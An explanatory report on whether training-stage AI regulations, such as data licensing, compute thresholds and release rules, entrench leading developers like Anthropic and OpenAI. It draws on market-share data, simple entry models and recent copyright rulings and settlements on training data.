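# Do Restrictions on Training AI Models Entrench the Leading Developers?

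## What is a training-stage restriction, and what would count as entrenchment?

Some government rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to how a company makes a model, such as what data the model may learn from, how much computing power the company can use before extra duties apply, and what tests it must run before selling the model. Other rules apply to how people use the finished system, whoever built it, such as when an employer screens job applicants with it. A common worry is that rules on making models shield incumbents (developers already selling models at or near the highest capability level) from challengers (newer or smaller developers trying to compete with them).

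People who study the market disagree about how much this matters. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Chilson (2025) described AI as intensely competitive and named overregulation as the biggest threat to that competition. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) expected the industry to grow less competitive because of its own economics. Both could be right, since a rule can further reduce competition in a market that is already concentrating by itself.

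### From data to use

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and fairly simple code that runs them. To make one, a developer gathers text, images and computer code, some scraped from the web and some bought from publishers, and filters out the junk. The developer then carries out a large training run, called pretraining, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the data. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly the scale at which current laws start to impose extra duties.

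The developer then trains the model further on narrower material, such as worked examples, human ratings and tasks that software can grade. This later training turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out a job. Testing covers both ordinary abilities and dangerous ones, such as helping with cyberattacks. The developer can release the model by selling access over the internet, or by publishing the parameters so that anyone can download and run them (an open-weight model). Customers then use the model, often inside products that other companies build.

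In practice the order is messier. Developers test during training, keep training after release, and put their own models to work internally before the public sees them. Still, most rules take hold at a recognisable point:

| Stage | Example of a rule that takes hold there | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Developers need a licence for the copyrighted works they train on | Training-stage rule |
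| Large training run | Developers need permission to start a run above a set size | Training-stage rule |
| Later training | Developers may not train on the output of another firm's model | Training-stage rule |
| Testing | Developers must check a trained model for dangerous abilities | Release-stage rule |
| Release | Developers must publish a safety report or wait for approval | Release-stage rule |
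| Use | Employers must check a hiring tool for bias | Use rule |

A training-stage rule restricts how a model is made or adds to the cost of making it. It can apply to the training data, the compute, or whether a training run may go ahead. A release-stage rule applies after training ends and before the model is publicly available. A use rule governs what people do with a finished system, whoever built the model.

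AI rules can also be sorted by the actor who bears the duty, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) do in *Mapping AI Policy*. They counted over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, and objected that the press files them all under "AI legislation". Their categories are chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, supporting platforms and end users. Chips, cloud and data sit upstream of the training run, so restrictions there mostly work as training-stage rules. Duties on model developers are harder to classify, because they can apply at almost any stage. Curl and Rozenshtein leave out copyright in training data, since their subject is harm from using AI. An analysis of competition has to include it, because a licence fee is a direct charge on making a model.

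The phrase "pre-training evaluation" is especially confusing. It can mean a risk assessment that the developer carries out before a run begins, when there is no model to test and the assessor has to extrapolate from smaller models and the planned compute. It can also mean a test of a trained model before release, which is more clearly called "pre-deployment evaluation". If a regulator objects before the run, the developer has no model but keeps the money it would have spent on training. An objection after training mainly delays sales of a model the developer has already paid for.

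Few laws require a risk assessment before a training run. Most rules that people call training restrictions use compute mainly to decide who must comply. Under California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), for example, training compute helps determine which developers are covered, but a central duty, publishing a report on the model, comes due at release. Grouping such release rules with data licences and permits for training runs would muddle any comparison with use rules, so there are three classes to compare: training restrictions, release rules triggered by training compute, and use rules.

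### Expensive, concentrated, entrenched

People arguing about AI rules often conflate three claims: that a rule makes development expensive, that a few firms dominate the market, and that no one can displace those firms. None of these claims implies the others. For example, designing and building cars costs billions, yet the world has dozens of carmakers.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold a market's sales. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. Firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms give 1,000, and a monopolist gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same score, which is 3.3 in the four-firm example. Under the merger guidelines that US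 antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The threshold in the 2010 guidelines was 2,500.

The index measures concentration at one point in time, but entrenchment depends on whether the same firms stay on top over the years. Suppose two markets each have three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% every year, for an HHI of 3,800. In one, the same companies hold the same places for a decade. In the other, a startup takes the top spot within two years and the old leader drops to third. The HHI is the same for both. The index can also miss entrenchment when shares are fairly even. Five firms with 20% each score 2,000, but they are entrenched if a rule permanently keeps everyone else out.

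This is why entry and turnover among the leaders matter alongside market shares. Corrigan wants a contestable market, one that firms can enter and leave fairly easily. His cautionary example is the telephone company AT&T, whose Bell Labs invented the answering machine and kept it off the market for fear of harming the phone business. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free, and economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%.

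A rule entrenches incumbents if it gives them a lasting advantage that makes them harder to displace than they would be without the rule. Comparing the two situations is the hard part, and it requires some idea of what the market already looks like.

### The market in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, had their models tied on a capability score in late November and called the frontier a two-horse race. Google also makes frontier models but has lost ground with business customers. The most detailed shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic (so some caution is in order). They cover what businesses spend on API access, the channel through which software sends requests to a model:

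| Share of enterprise API spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 5% |
| HHI from the three named firms | 2,770 | 4,067 |

The other firms barely affect the total. Even if one company held their entire combined share, it would add only 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026. In one year, the market went from being as concentrated as one with about 3.6 equal-sized firms to one with about 2.5.

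OpenAI leads instead when companies are asked to name their main platform for building AI agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey in which 33% of 162 companies named OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic. On those shares the HHI stays below 2,500 however the remaining 32% is divided, because no other platform beat Google. Chilson objects to treating AI as a single market, since chips, cloud services, models and applications each have their own economics. The HHI differs by more than 1,500 points between the two measures, which gives his objection some support.

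Anthropic's and OpenAI's reported revenues are not directly comparable. Anthropic's annual run rate (recent sales scaled up to a year) was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). But when a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain sales (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). One attempt to estimate OpenAI's run rate using Anthropic's method gave about $70 billion.

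The lead has changed hands quickly, however one counts. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, called OpenAI the clear market leader and listed Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded two years earlier, as one of the other players. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's went from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The market is highly concentrated, but these numbers don't show entrenchment so far, because a five-year-old company has overtaken the leader.

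The most widely used challengers are Chinese makers of open-weight models, whose best models trail the leaders' by some months. Open models handled 19% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) that US businesses used in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo figures, attributes this to price, with open models averaging about $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70. At those prices, 19% of tokens works out to about 4% of spending.

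Chinese models take 89% of that small share. Moonshot AI's Kimi has 61% of spending on open models, DeepSeek 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American one, has 7%. Open models probably hold prices down for everybody, but their developers earn very little from US businesses to fund the next training run.

### Why the market concentrates anyway

Fixed costs, which do not grow with a firm's sales, are most of the explanation. If a model costs $5 billion to make, a developer with 100 million paying users has to recover $50 from each of them, and a developer with 5 million has to recover $1,000. Vipra and Korinek argued on these grounds that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. Chilson's best statistic, that 11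 developers built models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 during 2024, is consistent with their view. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so most of those developers were matching a model that was already about a year old.

Vipra and Korinek's 2023 argument assumed that serving a trained model is very cheap. That premise has weakened, because software agents now use tokens on a scale that human users never did. By Menlo Ventures' count, agents account for 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Serving them takes chips, so a shortage of compute now limits sales as well as training. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and expects to incur about half by the end of 2030.

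The same few suppliers also control much of the distribution. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three resell its models, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. A challenger without such a deal lacks both the chips and a sales channel where large companies already buy software. Capital widens the gap. When Anthropic filed to go public in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) pointed to the advantage the first lab to list would have in securing chips, data centers and talent. Anthropic listed in November and raised $81 billion. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they tend to go to the labs with the most money and chips.

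The standard counterexample is DeepSeek, which in January 2025 came close to the leading American models with far less computing power. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) concludes from that case that efficient design lowers compute costs at the margin but does not remove the advantage of scale. The 2026 spending shares are consistent with that conclusion, though a single cheap breakthrough could change that.

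These forces operate without regulation, so a rule entrenches incumbents only to the extent that challengers do worse under it than we would expect from these forces alone. Signs of this would be fewer entrants, a longer lag behind the leaders, and fewer changes at the top. A rising HHI can't settle whether a rule has had this effect. Anthropic and OpenAI gained 19 percentage points of API spending share in the past year, and 12 of those came from Google. Compliance costs are a poor explanation for Google's loss, because it can afford lawyers and safety testers more easily than either company. Menlo thinks customers' spending follows the most capable models.

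## How can a rule protect the firms it burdens?

A rule can cost a company money and still leave it better off if the rule costs rivals more or keeps some of them out of the market. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when this strategy is profitable and compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one quits. The large firm loses money faster than the smaller one because it sells more, and it may never earn the money back. Raising a rival's costs is profitable immediately, because the rival cuts its output and the price rises. The larger firm gains even if the rival stays in the market, and it doesn't need deep reserves. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

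A rule benefits the dominant firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $3 to the cost of each unit that small rivals sell and $1 to the cost of each unit the dominant firm sells. If the price goes up by $2, the dominant firm makes an extra $1 a unit. But if buyers can easily switch to an alternative, the price barely moves and the firm makes about $1 less a unit. In AI, that alternative could be a foreign open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover.

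A rule on AI could protect the firms it burdens in four main ways: through a fixed cost that large sellers can spread over more sales, control of an input that rivals need, an exemption or head start for firms that acted before the rule, or official discretion that favours firms the regulator already knows. A duty that binds only the leaders has the opposite effect.

### Fixed costs and the number of firms

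A standard model of entry shows how much a fixed cost matters. Identical firms sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to supply. Let *a* be the highest price any buyer would pay and *c* the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose the price is *a* − *Q* when the firms together sell *Q* units.

1. A firm that sells *q* units earns (*a* − *c* − *Q*) × *q* before fixed costs.
2. It expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when *a* − *c* − *Q* = *q*. Each firm's sales therefore equal the gap between price and unit cost.
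3. With *n* identical firms, *Q* = *nq*, so each firm sells *q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1).
4. Each firm's profit is *q* times the gap, or *q*². Writing *S* for (*a* − *c*)², that comes to *S*/(*n* + 1)².
5. New firms enter until this profit only just covers the fixed cost of entry, *F*. Setting the two equal gives *n* = √(*S*/*F*) − 1.

The numbers below are illustrative, with *S* = 100 throughout. The last column is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

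| Fixed cost *F* | Number of firms | Price minus unit cost | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 1,111 |
| 1.01 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1,117 |
| 2 | 6.07 | 1.41 | 1,647 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2,500 |

In a market of nine firms, adding 1% to the cost of entry removes a twentieth of one firm, so in practice none leaves. Quadrupling the cost removes five of the nine and doubles the margin that buyers pay. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) surveys a much wider range of models, including ones with varied products and price competition, and also finds that the number of firms falls with the fixed cost and rises with the size of the market.

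So a compliance bill has to be large next to what entry already costs before it can thin out a market. Take a rule that costs every firm $5 million, again as an illustration, and apply it to three markets that would each hold nine firms without it:

| Cost of entry before the rule | $5 million as a share of that cost | Firms left |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 9.0 |
| $50 million | 10% | 8.5 |
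| $2 million | 250% | 4.3 |

A $5 million data licence, a $5 million safety test and a $5 million audit of a hiring tool all add the same amount to *F*, whether the cost falls on training a model or on using one. But they fall in different markets. A charge on training frontier models falls on firms that already spend billions, while a charge on using them may fall on a software startup with a dozen staff. This is a reason to doubt that training-stage rules are always worse for competition, and it means that the size of a burden relative to the cost of entry matters more than the stage at which it falls.

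A royalty that rises with sales leaves room for more firms than a flat fee that raises the same sum from each firm. If each of the nine firms had to pay a lump sum of 1, *F* would double and about six firms would remain. If they instead paid 1 on every unit sold, *S* would shrink to 81 and eight firms would remain, each paying 1 in total.

Fewer firms can leave buyers and sellers better off overall. *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes by Polo, shows that free entry in this model brings in too many firms, because each newcomer takes some of its sales from the others and has to pay the fixed cost again. With *S* = 100 and *F* = 1, the best number is between three and four. But a rule that reduces the number of firms by raising the fixed cost wipes out the savings. The combined benefit to buyers and sellers is 40.5 with nine firms at the old cost. Four firms would give 44 at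 the old cost, but only 32 at the new one. Polo adds that free entry can also bring in too few firms when products differ.

### Who gains from a cost that everybody pays?

In the simple version, no firm gains from the rule because entry drives profit to zero both before and after it. But a firm can gain when the number of firms must be a whole number. Let *S* = 100 and the fixed cost *F* = 7. Two firms each earn 11.1 and keep 4.1 after the fixed cost, and a third stays out because it would earn only 6.25. Now suppose a rule raises every firm's fixed cost to 11.2. Both firms would lose money if they stayed, so one leaves. The survivor earns 25 and keeps 13.8, more than three times its earlier profit, even though its fixed cost has risen by 4.2.

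Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that in most standard models of competition between a few firms, a firm can gain from a rule that raises fixed costs, including its own, by driving out a rival. This can work even if the firm pays more to comply than its rivals do and is somewhat less efficient than the one it drives out. Compliance costs suit this strategy because they are usually fixed. The argument's weak point is explaining why the rival would be the one to leave. Hviid and Olczak answer that no firm would lobby for a higher cost and then quit, so rivals can infer from the lobbying that the firm means to stay. The argument therefore requires a firm with real influence over the rule and a market with so few competitors that losing one matters, since in a market of nine equal firms, the others would gain little if one left.

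An incumbent can also respond to higher entry costs by changing how open its model is. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer whose openness helps a second developer enter. When entry is cheap, the newcomer can enter even if the incumbent closes its model. At a middling entry cost, the incumbent can keep the newcomer out by restricting openness, so it does this and charges the monopoly price. When entry is very expensive, the incumbent can open its model fully without attracting a competitor. A modest new cost could therefore do more harm than its size suggests if it moves a market from cheap entry to the middle range.

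### When firms choose their own fixed costs

In AI, developers set most of *F* themselves when they decide how much to spend on training. Sutton built his theory in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) on the distinction between exogenous and endogenous sunk costs. A sunk cost is money a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Technology or law sets exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, while firms choose endogenous ones, such as advertising and research, to win customers.

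Exogenous and endogenous costs have different effects as a market grows. With an exogenous cost of 1, raising *S* from 100 to 400 makes room for 19 firms instead of 9. With endogenous costs, a larger market makes leadership more valuable, so firms spend the extra revenue trying to outdo one another. Polo illustrates this with a simple advertising model in which a firm's market share depends on how much it spends relative to its rivals. If a firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets about 2.8 times the rival's sales, the market never holds more than three firms, however large it gets.

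Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang's *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (1996) later confirmed most of his predictions, including that markets with endogenous sunk costs have a higher minimum level of concentration. But for plain commodities, *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemicals, found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This is probably because firms that can't recover their investment stay in the market.

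If frontier AI follows Sutton's pattern, ordinary compliance costs should hardly affect the number of frontier developers, because the spending race already limits it. A cap on training spending, however, could in principle make room for more firms. Suppose developers compete for a fixed pool of 100 in gross profit, with the same response to spending as above and an exogenous cost of 1. Without a cap, the market holds fewer than three firms, each spending about 34. With spending capped at 9, it would hold ten. This calculation assumes that all firms start at the same time. If incumbents could keep selling models they trained before the cap at a cost above it, the same rule would protect them.

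### Inputs, exemptions and familiar names

A rule can give someone control of a previously unrestricted input by requiring a licence to use it. The owner can then license it to a single developer, or at a price only the largest can pay. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes the classic case, in which the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with power companies to withhold electricity from its rivals. Alcoa bought no electricity under these contracts, which served only to make it harder for its rivals to get. Even a contract with the same terms for everyone can burden some firms more than others. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive producers than for large, mechanised ones.

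Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, doubts that data works like Alcoa's electricity. Developers can often substitute open datasets, synthetic data or a customer's own records, or adapt an existing open-weight model instead of training from scratch. An exclusive licence can also give an owner a reason to clean up its data and offer it lawfully. He would ask whether each deal closes off a substantial part of the market without offsetting benefits. That seems the right test, and the answer depends on how good the substitutes are for the particular data. Abbott also firmly believes in the fixed-cost channel, and expects rules aimed at large technology firms to protect them from competitors.

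Incumbents benefit more reliably from a rule that exempts them than from one that burdens every firm. Suppose four firms are already in the market from the table, each having paid a fixed cost of 1, when a rule raises that cost to 4 for newcomers only. A fifth firm would earn 2.8 before paying the fixed cost, so it stays out. The four incumbents each continue to earn 4, or 3 after their fixed cost. If the rule had covered every firm, there would still have been four firms, but they would have made no profit.

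Environmental law has many such rules. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) surveys standards that are stricter for new factories, power plants and cars than for old ones. Stavins gives decent reasons for them, since retrofitting is often expensive and changing the rules midway seems unfair. He also gives a political reason: existing firms can lobby, while the firms that would have entered later mostly don't exist yet. Because replacing old equipment triggers the stricter standard, owners run it for longer, and pollution can rise for a time. Requiring permits for new training runs while leaving existing models on sale would have the same structure.

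Officials can favour incumbents without meaning to. The economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and many scholars read any advantage for large firms as proof of this. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled a regulator that no producer controls, using drug approval as the main example. The regulator learns about a product's dangers from a stream of test results and cannot easily withdraw an approval, so it has reason to wait. It knows more about firms that have applied many times and needs less new evidence to decide on their products, so these firms get faster approvals even when their safety reputation is below average. The first firms to treat a given disease also wait less than later firms with better drugs, because patients press hardest when they have no treatment. Large companies can also absorb delays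 that may cripple a startup.

A regulator's mistakes can favour either large or small firms, depending on how long testing takes. In Carpenter and Ting's model, from *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, firms decide how much testing to do before they apply. When testing is short, the regulator wrongly rejects mostly small firms and wrongly approves mostly large ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. AI developers test models for weeks or months, while drug trials take years, so the short case seems to fit AI better, though this is a guess.

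### When only the leaders carry the duty

Some rules exempt smaller firms instead of older ones, and these should help challengers. Polo describes markets where a few strong firms operate alongside a fringe of identical small firms that just break even. If something makes the strong firms sell less, small firms enter and replace the lost sales, so total output and price stay the same.

Suppose *S* is still 100, *F* is still 1 for the small firms, and one leader has a unit cost 4 lower than theirs. The leader sells 5 units and four small firms sell 1 each, which gives the leader 56% of the market. If a duty that binds only the leader then adds 2 to its unit cost, it sells 3 units, six small firms sell 1 each, and its share drops to 33%. Buyers pay the same price as before. This result depends on the duty raising the cost of each sale. A yearly safety report would cost the same however much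 the leader sold, so the leader would pay for it out of profit and sell just as much.

A duty that applies only to leading developers can also slow them down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading AI developer and a follower that learns from it. It distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. The two differ if the follower covers the same ground at a different speed. If the leader stopped, a follower eight months behind and moving twice as fast as the leader did over that ground would catch up in four months. Some of the follower's speed comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and in the model this spreading ends if the follower overtakes. A leaders-only duty should therefore close the gap more easily than it creates a new leader.

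### What the evidence should show

Each channel leaves different traces:

| Channel | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Entry falls where the burden is large next to the cost of entry, and hardly changes where entry costs billions |
| Control of an input | Incumbents hold exclusive or very expensive deals for inputs without good substitutes, and challengers who lack them make worse products |
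| Exemption or head start | Firms rush to act before the cut-off date, keep exempt assets in use for longer, and meet fewer newcomers afterwards |
| Official discretion | Familiar firms get approval sooner than newcomers whose products are equally safe |
| Duty on leaders only | Followers close the gap and gain market share, though some may stay just under the threshold |

The entry model leaves out several things that could change these predictions, including delay and uncertainty. If a model sells for twelve months before something better replaces it, a three-month approval process takes away a quarter of each firm's revenue. In the nine-firm example, that has the same effect as raising the cost of entry by a third, far more than most paperwork would. The delay hurts a newcomer more because it has nothing else to sell while it waits. On uncertainty, Pindyck calculated that, under reasonable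 assumptions, risk makes the full sunk cost of entry far larger than the direct outlay, so a vague rule may deter more entry than an expensive one with clear terms.

The model also treats every rule as pure cost. If a safety standard made customers trust AI more, and so widened the gap between the highest price they would pay and unit cost from 10 to 12, the cost of entry could rise by 44% and the market would still hold nine firms. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model AI developers and the specialists who adapt their models. They found that suitable standards on both groups can leave both better off than no regulation, because each can rely on the other to invest in safety, while weak standards on the specialists alone can backfire. A developer that asks for regulation may therefore have a motive other than shutting out rivals.

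The biggest omission is innovation. The nine firms sell the same product indefinitely, and a tenth can only offer more of it. Real challengers in AI have gained ground by building something better or much cheaper. A rule that stopped one such challenger could protect the incumbents for years without changing the number of firms.

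## What must developers pay for training data?

Copyright puts a clearer price on an input than any other training-stage rule. A developer has to copy a work to train on it, and where that copying needs permission, the owner can charge for it or refuse. What a developer owes at the end of 2026 depends on where it copies the works, how it obtained them, and how much of them the finished model reproduces.

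| Act | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying works to train a model | Fair use in two trial-court rulings on language models, but not in an appeal ruling on a search tool that competed with the owner | Free if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | Needs permission, except for non-commercial research |
| Keeping pirated copies | Needs permission, on the one ruling so far | Needs permission | Needs permission |
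| Reproducing protected text in answers | Unsettled | Needs permission, on a German ruling; the EU's top court has a case pending | Needs permission if the model reproduces a substantial part |

### Fair use in the American courts

An American developer that copies works without permission can plead fair use. The judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* counts over 70 lawsuits that copyright owners had filed against AI companies by the end of 2025. Courts have ruled on fair use in very few of them, and the two rulings about language models came out in the same week of June 2025.

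In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and that Anthropic could also buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. He did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library. Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair use and artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that purpose and market effect mattered most both in this case and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later.

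Meta won *Kadrey*, but on narrow grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing ones, which would usually defeat a fair use defence. The thirteen authors suing Meta had produced no evidence that this was happening, so he ruled for Meta, but only against them. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use, and attributes Meta's win to the other side's poor lawyering. Nobody had appealed the fair use ruling as of July 2026. The authors also say that Meta's download software passed their books on to other users, which the ruling did not decide.

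The first appeal ruling on AI training, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, came on 29 September 2026 and involved a challenger in legal search. Three University of Toronto students had founded Ross Intelligence to answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross already had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it lacked examples of which passages answer which questions. It asked to license the content of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

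Ross then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. The contractor's staff took many of the memos' questions from Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by Westlaw's editors. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, upheld that result for the appeals panel because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete directly with it. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function on the headnotes.

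Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, four years before any judge rejected its fair use defence, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross could have trained on something else, as Thomson Reuters argued, but a contractor would presumably have charged more to write questions from scratch.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Ross's tool only returned existing text, and the panel stressed that generative AI was not at issue. The court's decisions also don't bind judges in California or New York, where most of the large cases are. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the panel's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright cannot protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote that closely tracks a judge's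 own sentence is a natural candidate for merger. If that criticism is right, the panel gave Thomson Reuters some control over the use of the law itself as training material.

Copyright owners argue that unlicensed training costs them the fee they could have charged for it. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument, reasoning that an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles it to one. The trial judge in *Ross*, however, did count harm to a potential market for training data. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that robust markets for training licences now exist. If judges accept that argument, each licence that a rich developer signs will make it slightly harder for everyone else to train without one.

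The next ruling on a language model will probably come from one of two cases:

- **Song lyrics.** Universal, Concord and ABKCO say that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training on them and in Claude's answers. Anthropic replies that training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Judge Eumi Lee heard both sides on 21 October without ruling. She seemed open to the defence, and Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* has her suggesting that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. A separate suit over more than 20,000 songs failed in November, though the publishers can amend it and try again.
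- **News and books.** *The New York Times* and many authors are suing OpenAI in New York. The last written arguments on fair use were due on 6 November, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) found no hearing date when the judge set that deadline.

### The price of a pirated book

The largest payment for training data so far was for taking it unlawfully. Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz* for $1.5 billion after Alsup's ruling left it facing a trial over its pirated library. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too large. AP (2026) reported that authors and publishers would get about $3,000 a book, and that they had filed claims for about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered.

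Anthropic settled because of how American law calculates damages. If a work's owner registered it in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the ordinary minimum totals about $360 million, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic paid, and the maximum for wilful infringement totals about $72 billion.

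In the settlement, the authors gave up only their claims about Anthropic's past conduct. They can still sue over what Claude writes, and the payment does not license Anthropic to train on their books in future. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. The fund excludes most of the roughly seven million files Anthropic downloaded, many of which were duplicates or books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time.

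The price of training on a book therefore varies widely with how a developer obtains it. HarperCollins offered authors a deal in late 2024 under which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 a title for three years of training use, split evenly between author and publisher. An infringer paid about $3,000 a book in the settlement. A developer that follows Alsup's ruling can buy a copy instead. At an assumed $20 each, 482,000 printed books would cost under $10 million before scanning, less than a hundredth of the settlement. If higher courts agree with Alsup, developers would pay for licences more for convenience, a clean file and protection from lawsuits than for permission.

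### Opting out in Europe

A 2019 EU directive provides a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Anyone with lawful access to works can copy them for this purpose, including commercially. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and a developer then needs a licence. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of. The EU's AI Act also requires developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. This requirement is meant to apply even if they train the models elsewhere.

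Much then depends on what counts as opting out. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture was linked in LAION, a large public dataset of image links and captions. The website hosting the picture had banned automated copying in its terms of use. The court held that a ban in ordinary prose was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. The same conclusion looks more doubtful for copying done today, because language models can read terms of use.

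In *Like Company v Google*, its first generative AI case, the Court of Justice of the European Union has been asked whether the exception covers training generative models at all. A Hungarian publisher says Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and repeated them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the court decline to answer the training questions. He saw no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, and did not think training was an "online use" of press articles, the kind of use the publisher's special right covers.

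Szpunar (2026) went on to discuss training anyway. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, he treats it as copying that needs a legal basis and places it within the mining exception. But he finds that chatbots with search can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when they fetch articles and write answers from them (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judges don't have to follow him. If they do, press publishers will be in a stronger position to charge when a chatbot looks up their articles than when a developer trains on them, and a company that built a chatbot on someone else's model could owe fees too.

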